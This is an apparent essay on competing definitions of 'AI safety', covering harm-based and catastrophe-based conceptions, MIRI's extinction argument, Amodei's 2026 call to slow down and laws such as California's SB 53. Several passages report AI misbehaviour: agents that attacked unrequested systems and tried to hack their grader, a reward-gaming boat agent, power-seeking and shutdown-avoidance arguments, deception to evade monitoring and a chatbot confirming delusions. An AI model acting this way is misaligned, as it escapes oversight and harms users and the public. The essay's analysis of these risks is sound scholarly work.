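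The count is good evidence that a lot of research with a safety motive has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about what people mean by "AI safety". Anyone who searches for "robust" and "machine learning" will find many papers on classifiers that tolerate bad data, whose authors may never have thought of themselves as part of this field. The search also missed most preprints and all of the online forums where people who worry about extinction do much of their writing, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. And a technical category says little about motive. Somebody could study goals that conflict with human preferences because of a badly behaved robot arm or because of the end of the world. (The field was also less practical than one might expect from the review's emphasis on current systems, since only 7 of the 383 papers were mainly about real-world testing.)

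In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defined safety in the opposite way and got almost the opposite result. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe counted as safety, while work on discrimination and loss of privacy counted as ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Direct harm to society was mentioned in 78% of the ethics papers but 11% of the safety papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

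Each paper could go into only one main category, so a paper mostly about racial bias would have counted as ethics. This sorting partly explains the gap between 11% and 78%. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish give Silva more direct evidence, because the companies chose the categories in them. In most of these frameworks, the company states what it will do if a model becomes dangerous in weapons development, cyber-attacks or loss of control, but sets no such trigger for discrimination. Silva names two exceptions, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. The overall pattern supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim about the operative concept, at least for companies.

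### Asking which concept would be best

Harding and Kirk-Giannini try to settle the matter through conceptual engineering rather than by counting uses of the phrase. In conceptual engineering, philosophers ask what a concept ought to be, given what people need it for. Feminist philosophers have used a practical form of the method, ameliorative inquiry, to revise concepts such as gender. They state the purposes a concept should serve, then change the concept to serve them better.

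They want the concept of AI safety both to explain what unites the standard examples of AI safety research and to help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They don't think a definition harms anybody directly. But the boundaries of a field influence who gets funding and which experts politicians consult, which can affect how much harm occurs.

One purpose of a definition of AI safety is to explain what unites the field. It isn't obvious why a philosopher writing about whether AI would seek power and a programmer building a detector for odd inputs belong in the same field. Under the Safety Conception, both belong because they are trying to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much of the standard technical work, because researchers do most of it on present models and it has no special connection to catastrophe. The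 Engineering Conception would exclude the philosopher. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would include research that isn't about harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to see what would unite such a field.

This part of the argument is fairly convincing against the Engineering Conception but less so against the Catastrophic Conception. A field with one distant goal can include general tools that help reach it, just as cancer research includes basic work on how cells divide. Somebody who cares only about catastrophe could welcome experiments on present models for that reason.

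For the purpose of reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm from AI they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult experts according to how much they know about preventing it.
- The Catastrophic Scenario works in the same way, except that only catastrophic harm from future systems counts.
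- In the Engineering Scenario all harms count, but projects have to use engineering methods and the experts have to be engineers.

They conclude that the Safe Scenario would reduce harm most effectively, because each of the other scenarios automatically puts some useful work at a disadvantage. They therefore recommend that researchers on social and catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders support projects that don't claim to reduce catastrophic risk.

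### Whether the conclusion is built in

The Safe Scenario wins this comparison almost by definition. Let *P* be all the projects that aim to reduce harm from AI, and *C* the ones that aim to reduce future catastrophe. Let *H(S)* be the harm that a set of projects *S* would prevent. With the same budget *b*, the best choice from the larger set can't be worse than the best choice from the smaller one:

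$$\max_{S \subseteq P,\ \mathrm{cost}(S) \le b} H(S) \;\ge\; \max_{S \subseteq C,\ \mathrm{cost}(S) \le b} H(S)$$

A community that works on every kind of harm from AI could always choose the same projects as a community that works on only some kinds. So if the purpose is to reduce harm, and the wider community always picks the projects that reduce it most, no evidence could favour a narrower field.

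The Safety Conception determines what belongs to the field, but not how to rank projects within it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add the ranking when they describe the Safe Scenario, and their argument depends mostly on that ranking. A field defined this broadly could just as well allocate money by fashion or seniority.

Each scenario also contains only one community. If AI safety dealt only with catastrophe, people in AI ethics could still work on discrimination, and a government could fund both. It would be fairer to compare one wide field with two narrower ones that divide the work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the word "safety" attracts money and political attention that a field called "ethics" doesn't get. That may well be right, but it is a claim about politics that comparing the scenarios doesn't establish.

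Some of their other arguments, including one about gatekeeping, don't depend on the setup. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a present model, and under the Catastrophic Conception only the team that connected its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. That connection depends on present and future systems being similar enough, and the researchers most likely to spell it out are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. This looks like a real drawback of the narrow definition. The Safety Conception has a milder version of the same problem, though. If one team wants to make a model reliable to prevent harm and another wants to do so to sell more advertising, only the first is doing AI safety, even if their experiments are identical.

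### Competing on merit

People who worry about catastrophe might fear that a field covering every kind of harm would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on preventing catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. If that work prevents more harm than other work, the wider field will fund it on its merits. If it doesn't, as they suspect, then a field devoted to catastrophe was making people less safe.

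The reply is correct for an ideal community. It also means that much of the dispute is about facts. Someone who thinks that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction could accept the Safety Conception and still want most of the money to go to preventing extinction.

Institutions have to estimate the merit of safety projects, and some kinds of merit are easier to estimate than others. Suppose reviewers in a field that covers every kind of harm can fund one of two projects. A chatbot project will prevent 10 units of harm, with results everyone can see within a year. A disaster project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would do 50,000 units of harm, so it prevents 50 units on average. Reviewers who insist on visible results will choose the chatbot project, and their field will do a fifth as much good as one that funds only work on disasters. But if the chance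 is really 1 in 10,000, the disaster project prevents only 5 units on average, and the field that funds only work on disasters will do half as much good as the other. Nobody can measure these chances well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess, and they offer this as an argument for the wide definition. It is also a reason to expect reviewers to favour such work more than it deserves.

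Co-authorship patterns give some indirect evidence of how well the field could compare its projects. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the connections between the two. People who rarely work together are poorly placed to judge each other's projects. The separation isn't complete, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show how funders make decisions.

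The comparison would be hard even for well-informed reviewers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted 3,550 papers by the risks they covered. It found seven areas of overlap between AI ethics and AI safety research, such as poor benchmarks and models that nobody can interpret. Other subjects belonged almost entirely to one field, such as algorithms that manage people at work in ethics and AI agents that collude with one another in safety. Reviewers would need a common scale to rank those two subjects on merit.

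MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is an attempt at such a scale. The project asked more than 270 experts from all areas of AI risk to judge how severe different harms would be and how likely they were to become catastrophic. That is a start, but ranking risks isn't enough to rank projects, because there may be no available project that would do much to reduce a severe risk.

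Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed over 4,000 researchers, and only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. If researchers simply followed their own worries, work on preventing catastrophe might get little support. But researchers who worry most about something else could still think that preventing extinction gets too little funding.

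At the conferences that Silva studied, however, research on highly capable systems grew faster than research on discrimination, although nobody had shown that it prevented more harm. Governments don't seem to rank by merit either. When Britain renamed its institute, it stopped the institute from working on bias, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the change as an explicit shift from safety to security. So the reply about merit offers little reassurance to people who worry about catastrophe or bias. A wide field could protect either kind of work by reserving part of its budget for it, but it would have to give up the pure ranking that the Safe Scenario depends on.

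### Concept creep

Widening the word "safety" may have drawbacks. Fearnley and Habli compare this widening to concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the way harm-related concepts expand over time. In the 1970s, for example, psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. Later they applied it to new kinds of cases, such as adults in workplaces and behaviour online (horizontal creep), and to milder cases, such as acts that were unintentional or happened only once (vertical creep).

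Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of safety in AI has expanded in two directions from the engineers' definition. Horizontally, it has come to include systemic injustices and existential risks. Vertically, it has moved down from severe psychological injury to emotional wellbeing in general. A social media feed that makes people compare themselves unfavourably with others can now be a safety problem. Part of the reason is that AI can hold intimate conversations with lonely people, which older technology such as power stations could not do.

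They see two main benefits. People who manage risks would look at more of what an AI system does, including how different risks interact. Safety cases should also become clearer. A developer could no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury, so it would have to say which harms it considered and for whom it reduced them to an acceptable level.

One objection to defining safety this broadly is that the word may become too vague to guide anybody. After a 2023 summit on AI safety, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the American agency for workplace safety also responsible for discrimination and layoffs. The broad definition has also contributed to conflict between factions, as some people object to including injustice and others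 to including extinction.

The last drawback is safetywashing, in which a company presents general improvements in its models as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli worry that this becomes easier when people confuse safety with other good properties. But companies could probably exploit either definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the same word to argue against the narrow one, since a company that talks only about future catastrophe can sound responsible while it resists rules on its present products.

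Early safety work on language models put a lot of effort into racial and gender bias. Krueger says in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that this focus made it easier for the Trump administration and the technology industry to dismiss AI safety as "wokeness", along with widely shared concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion has been good overall. Whether it counts as creep depends on which meaning of safety one starts from. They start from safety engineering, so for them extinction is a late addition. In Krueger's history, people worried about extinction adopted the phrase and broadened it to include everyday accidents. Either way, Fearnley and Habli advise people to state which conception of safety they are using. That would let a company claim that its product is safe from one kind of harm without implying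 anything about the others.

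## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe from more capable systems

People who hold the Catastrophic Conception often state it openly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, who describe the AI safety problem as the danger that advanced AI "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, fears that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Others are less strict. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues asked for an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", which leaves some room for ordinary harm. All of these people can accept that chatbots hurt people now, but they think preventing a catastrophe is a different job.

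### MIRI's argument for expecting extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that influenced the field from its early days. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including science and warfare. If researchers build it with anything like their current methods, MIRI believes, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The argument has four steps:

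1. AI progress won't stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

For the first step, MIRI points to the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is easier than growing a bigger brain. Go is a favourable case for AI because a program can play itself millions of times and get the result of each game immediately. Still, this step has held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".

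The other steps draw on an older line of reasoning. People want AI that can carry out long tasks alone, so developers build systems that choose actions to bring about results. Training gives developers only loose control over which results those systems pursue. In a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, for instance, a program learning a boat-racing game drove in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. More money, computers and influence would help a system reach almost any goal, and being switched off would make that harder. A system capable enough to act on this could come into conflict with people even if it had no hostility toward them.

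The conclusion needs all four steps. If each has a 95% chance of being true, given the ones before it, then the chance that all four are true is about 81%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 50% each it is 6%. So fairly modest disagreements about the steps can separate people who expect extinction from people who think it unlikely. (A low result doesn't mean there is little danger overall, because terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI had no goals of its own.)

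### Why catastrophe might need its own field

Hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be terrible, but advocates of a separate field to prevent it also have to show that ordinary safety work would neglect the risk.

People who define safety this way usually start with the size of the loss. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later, and making chatbots more polite could not plausibly prevent that much harm.

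The loss would also be irreversible, which changes how risk adds up over time. Suppose some kind of accident has a 1% chance of happening each year. If people can recover from it, they will have one about every hundred years and carry on. If they can't recover, the chance of getting through *n* years is

$$(1 - 0.01)^n$$

Over 50 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe comes to about 61%. A risk that looks tolerable in any one year would therefore mean about a 39% chance of catastrophe within a working lifetime.

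Irreversibility also prevents people from learning in the usual way, by studying a failure after it happens. OpenAI built its test of long, difficult conversations after Adam Raine had died, and used it to improve its models. After an extinction, nobody would be left to learn from what went wrong. Developers can learn from weaker systems, near misses and theory, but the first system that could take over has to be one that doesn't try to, or that people can stop.

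Companies may also have less commercial reason to prevent catastrophe. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety won't take care of itself, though it grants some truth to the view that customers will pay for safety as they use AI for more critical work. One difficulty is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, the expected cost to the world is $1 trillion, but the expected cost to shareholders is at most $20 billion, a fiftieth as much.

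This last reason is a weaker argument for a separate field than the others, because many present harms have the same problem. For example, hiring software unfairly rejects people who are not its customers, and many of them never find out.

### Soares on what a "safe" AGI would be

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, follows its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in counting an AGI as "safe" if there is at most a 50% chance that its release will kill over a billion people.

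No safety engineer would accept a 50% risk of mass death, and neither would Soares. Soares thinks almost all of the difficulty lies in reaching that threshold, which is why it is so low. Soares compares the problem to working with an unreliable circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer can run the circuit 10,001 times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, a team that knew how to get the risk of mass death down to 50% could probably get it much lower.

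The comparison is loose. Repeating the circuit helps because its errors are independent and harmless, but nobody can deploy a dangerous AGI 10,001 times and take the majority result. The comparison is more plausible as a claim about knowledge, because a team that had turned near-certain disaster into an even chance would have to understand something important about how these systems acquire goals.

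Soares also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a lethal one. Developers can already make systems that won't destroy the world, so a harmless but useless system doesn't count as progress, although it can count as safe under the harm-constraint view. Soares dislikes the word "safety", partly because it suggests that such a system would be a success, and prefers "alignment". Soares aims to use AI to make the long-term future go as well as possible, which is a much larger ambition than preventing harm.

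By this definition, a system could contribute to thousands of suicides and still count as safe. The definition may be fine for a researcher who needs a target, but it would be very misleading for a company to use it when telling customers that its product is safe.

### Christiano's worry about inoffensive products

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, argued in 2022 that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. He worked on alignment mainly because of a risk of irreversible catastrophe, which he put at around 10–20% in total.

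Christiano thought present systems were relevant too. The newly released ChatGPT made up facts and often repeated them when users objected, which Christiano counted as misalignment because its designers didn't want it to behave that way. Researchers could try out alignment methods on such failures. Christiano was particularly interested in training for honesty, which becomes harder when people can no longer check what an AI tells them.

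Companies were using alignment methods to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive. Christiano worried that if people came to see those products as the field's great successes, anyone annoyed by them might turn against alignment itself. Whether a chatbot writes sexual content or comments on politics is a decision for its developer, its customers and regulators. Solving alignment would let a developer carry out either decision. The only decision Christiano wanted to press on developers was not to deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

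Christiano, who was studying ways to detect when a model produces an answer for an unusual reason, made a related point in reply to a reader. Someone who mistook this research for an attempt to prevent self-driving cars from crashing would find many of the technical choices bizarre, and might fund or reject the work for the wrong reasons. This supports having a separate field, or at least separate reviewers. In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper agreed about the danger of a backlash but defended the connection between the two kinds of work.

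Something like the backlash Christiano predicted has happened, though mostly against the word "safety", as Krueger's remark about "wokeness" and Lutnick's about "censorship" illustrate. The British and American institutes went on testing for weapons and cyber-attacks under their new names, so the damage to work on preventing catastrophe was smaller than Christiano feared.

Another reader suggested that a backlash might be reasonable, because if a few companies built all the powerful AI and gave it the same ideology, a technique for making AI obey its designers would increase those companies' power over everybody else. Christiano replied that people who fear this should oppose the particular uses, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody can control AI.

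### Amodei and the laboratory staff in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". People have left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time two senior researchers who were staying at Anthropic backed up parts of what Coxon had written, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

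Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for companies' decisions to keep building anyway. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

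*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers the current risks low. Someone can therefore think both that today's products are mostly safe and that the companies making them may build AI that kills everyone. That view is hard to express if "safe" has only one meaning.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

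Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

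The plan in the essay has three steps:

- Outside evaluators get lasting, employee-like access to each leading company, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

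Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

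Amodei worries mostly about future systems but relies heavily on evidence from present ones. That evidence is about what the agents tended to do, and how much harm they did hardly matters to his argument. A company that counted only injuries and financial losses would have recorded the Hugging Face attack as a minor event.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first unilateral one by an AI company, but modest. It puts observers on site and doesn't by itself slow anything down. In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on self-improving AI, but still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

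### Catastrophic risk in state law

American states have written a version of the Catastrophic Conception into law. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy, gives its definition of catastrophic risk. The developer's model has to pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

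- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The number 50 is somewhat arbitrary. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill had set it at 100. The words "single incident" and the list of conduct probably exclude more harm than the number does, as some invented cases illustrate:

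| Case | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's replies contribute to one user's suicide | No | Too few victims, and conduct not on the list |
| The same happens to 1,000 users in a year | No | Each death is a separate incident |
| Hiring software unfairly rejects a million people | No | No death, serious injury or property damage |
| A chatbot's bad advice on food storage poisons 60 wedding guests | No | Conduct not on the list |
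| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that injures 60 people | Yes | More than 50 victims, and conduct on the list |

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, and these don't have to be large. A single injury qualifies if it results from loss of control of a model or from stolen model weights. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so the deception rule is probably the only one that could have covered it.

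SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false statements about those risks, but a false claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers would fall under other laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

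New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, so the same harms to users fall below its threshold. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws instead address bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

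### Is the danger too speculative?

The most common objection to the Catastrophic Conception is that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction or come close. Estimates of the risk also vary widely. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Hubinger's estimate is above 10%, Geoffrey Hinton's has gone from 10% to more than 50%, and MIRI expects extinction if companies continue as they are. Some of these figures cover different periods and outcomes, and none is based on an observed frequency.

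Even people who take the danger seriously accept part of this objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

One reply is that a risk can exist before any accident has happened. The court in the Science Museum case did not require anybody to have caught Legionnaires' disease. But it did have evidence of bacteria in a cooling tower, while until recently people worried about AI takeover had mostly arguments. The behavior of AI agents in 2026 is closer to that kind of evidence. It shows that systems can pursue a goal in ways nobody asked for, though not that a stronger system would try to kill everyone or succeed. The objection is now a better argument against precise estimates than against studying the problem. Even if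 the survey's typical respondent, who gave a 5% chance, was too high by a factor of 50, the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance would still amount to 8 million expected deaths.

A person can also give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that seems almost certain, such as misinformation. This may be why so few researchers in the University College London survey named extinction as their main worry.

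### Does the definition exclude the wrong people and suit the companies?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe, partly because a government that wants advice on "AI safety" may then never hear from people who study discrimination or privacy. Christiano would answer with a point he made in the exchange with readers, that the regulations needed for catastrophic risk are extremely different from those for discrimination.

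That is a decent reason to hold separate meetings, but a poor reason to reserve the word "safety" for one group. Even the narrow subject needs many kinds of expert. To assess the risks listed in SB 53, a developer would have to consult biologists, chemists and computer security specialists, most of whom have never written about superintelligence. Legislators can also deal with both subjects in the same session. Newsom signed SB 243, on companion chatbots, within weeks of SB 53.

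The charge of safetywashing is that talk of future catastrophe helps companies resist rules on present products. Silva's findings about company frameworks give this charge some support, and so does the companies' response to the risk of catastrophe. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. When Anthropic earlier proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI development, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

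Amodei's commitment to outside evaluators has since made that suspicion a little harder to sustain about Anthropic, though delaying a model would have been a much greater sacrifice for the company. The suspicion is also about companies, not the definition. MIRI holds the Catastrophic Conception as firmly as anyone, and it wants an aggressive response from governments that would hurt the companies' business much more than a law on companion chatbots would.

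## Whether present and long-term harms differ in kind

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak openly about the danger of extinction. In a 2023 interview with CNN, Hinton said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on biased AI, whose concerns he did not find "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) cites the interview as an example of how people usually divide the harms of AI into existential risks and social harms.

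If present and long-term harms are separate, preventing harm to today's users can help with long-term risk only indirectly, by teaching people something about later systems. But if the large harms grow out of the small ones, preventing the small ones would lower long-term risk directly.

### Four dimensions

People often call the two groups "near-term" and "long-term", as if the difference were only about time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers use these labels and found that they mix up four things:

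- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from existing AI or from much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or are speculating.
- **Extremity:** how large the harm is.

All four are matters of degree. One definition they quote, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that mostly arise once AI is much more advanced. This defines near-term issues by when they occur, but long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. A simple system whose effects last for generations doesn't fit well in either category.

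The labels also cause people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet.

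The table applies the four dimensions to a biased hiring tool, a chatbot that worsens a user's delusion, and an AI-enabled loss of human control. The placements are rough judgements.

| | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that worsens a delusion | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems, even simple ones | Existing chatbots | Mostly more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate, possibly lasting decades | Immediate, possibly lasting a lifetime | Perhaps years away, and permanent |
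| Certainty | High for the bias, low for its lasting effects | High that it happens, lower for how often | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for an applicant, large if the tool is widespread | Sometimes fatal for a user, usually small for society | Affects everybody |

The hiring tool shows how much the placement can depend on circumstances. Suppose a qualified applicant has a 30% chance of an unfair rejection from each of ten employers. The chance that all ten reject the applicant unfairly is about 6 in a million if the employers make their mistakes independently, but 30% if they all use the same tool and it makes the same mistake every time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about institutions in general, whose failures can become correlated when they depend on shared models.

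The effects could also last a long time. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality. But how long that inequality would last is unclear. Someone who worries about extinction may be thinking of millions of years, and it's hard to see how biased hiring software could matter for that long.

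*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often a chatbot could distort a user's picture of reality. The study used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude showed a severe potential for such distortion, for example by confirming a delusion or making up information. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Some users believed that agencies or relatives were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

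In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because people who come to harm may never return to say so. The classification is somewhat loose. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

None of the four dimensions separates the three examples cleanly. The best candidate for a difference in kind is permanence for humanity as a whole. A suicide is also irreversible, but other people survive and can prevent the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. They insist that evidence of severe disruption is not enough to establish any of these. A permanent outcome may well differ in kind from a bad conversation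 with a chatbot, but it doesn't follow that the causes are different.

### Present and future people

None of the four dimensions is about who suffers the harm. Some people think that worrying about extinction only makes sense if you give a lot of weight to people not yet born. Giving them that weight is an important part of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

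The longtermist argument is easiest to see with numbers. A charity can either save 1,000 people for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *F* the number who would live later if humanity survived, and *w* the weight given to each future person compared with a living one. If the risk of extinction falls by Δ*p*, the expected benefit, counted in lives, is

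$$\Delta p \times (N + wF)$$

If 8 billion people are alive and the charity gives no weight to future people, reducing the risk saves 80 lives on average, so it should save the 1,000 people instead. But if 10 trillion people would live later and they count equally, the expected benefit is about 100,000 lives. Even if each future person counts for only a hundredth as much as a living person, the benefit is equivalent to saving 1,080 living people, still slightly more than 1,000.

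There are reasonable objections to this. Nobody knows whether there would be 10 trillion future people or can measure a change of one in 100 million. Some philosophers think that morality is about making things better for particular people, and that a person who never exists isn't worse off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that AI safety's association with longtermism and related movements has troubled researchers who work on safe AI but don't share those views.

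They don't need to share them if the catastrophe could happen soon. Even if future people count for nothing, reducing the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 living people on average. The charity should prefer that to saving 1,000 for certain. A reduction of one in 8 million would save as many on average as the certain option. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is even remotely right, most of the people who would die are alive now, including many who use chatbots.

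The same argument works for a company that cares only about its present users. If a serious harm happened to one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users each week, there would be about 620,000 victims in ten years. A 1% chance of extinction in that time would mean about 12 million expected deaths among those users. The two figures would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 2,000. So people who hold the harm-constraint view can't leave out catastrophe just because they start from present users. They would have to argue that catastrophe is very unlikely or that nothing the company does would affect it.

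Living people could also lose much without dying. In their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count serious threats to living people's autonomy as existential. Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, would also count a world in which AI leaves people with so few resources that their lives are barely worth living.

Even if catastrophe would mostly hurt people alive today, disagreements remain, including over how likely it is and whether anybody can do useful work on it. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that worrying about advanced AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison holds up poorly now that researchers can study incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

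A third disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks the worst-off people should come first may choose to work on discrimination even if they believe the risk of extinction is substantial. It isn't clear that this choice follows from their view, because extinction would kill the worst-off too. Others may distrust small probabilities and prefer a benefit they can see.

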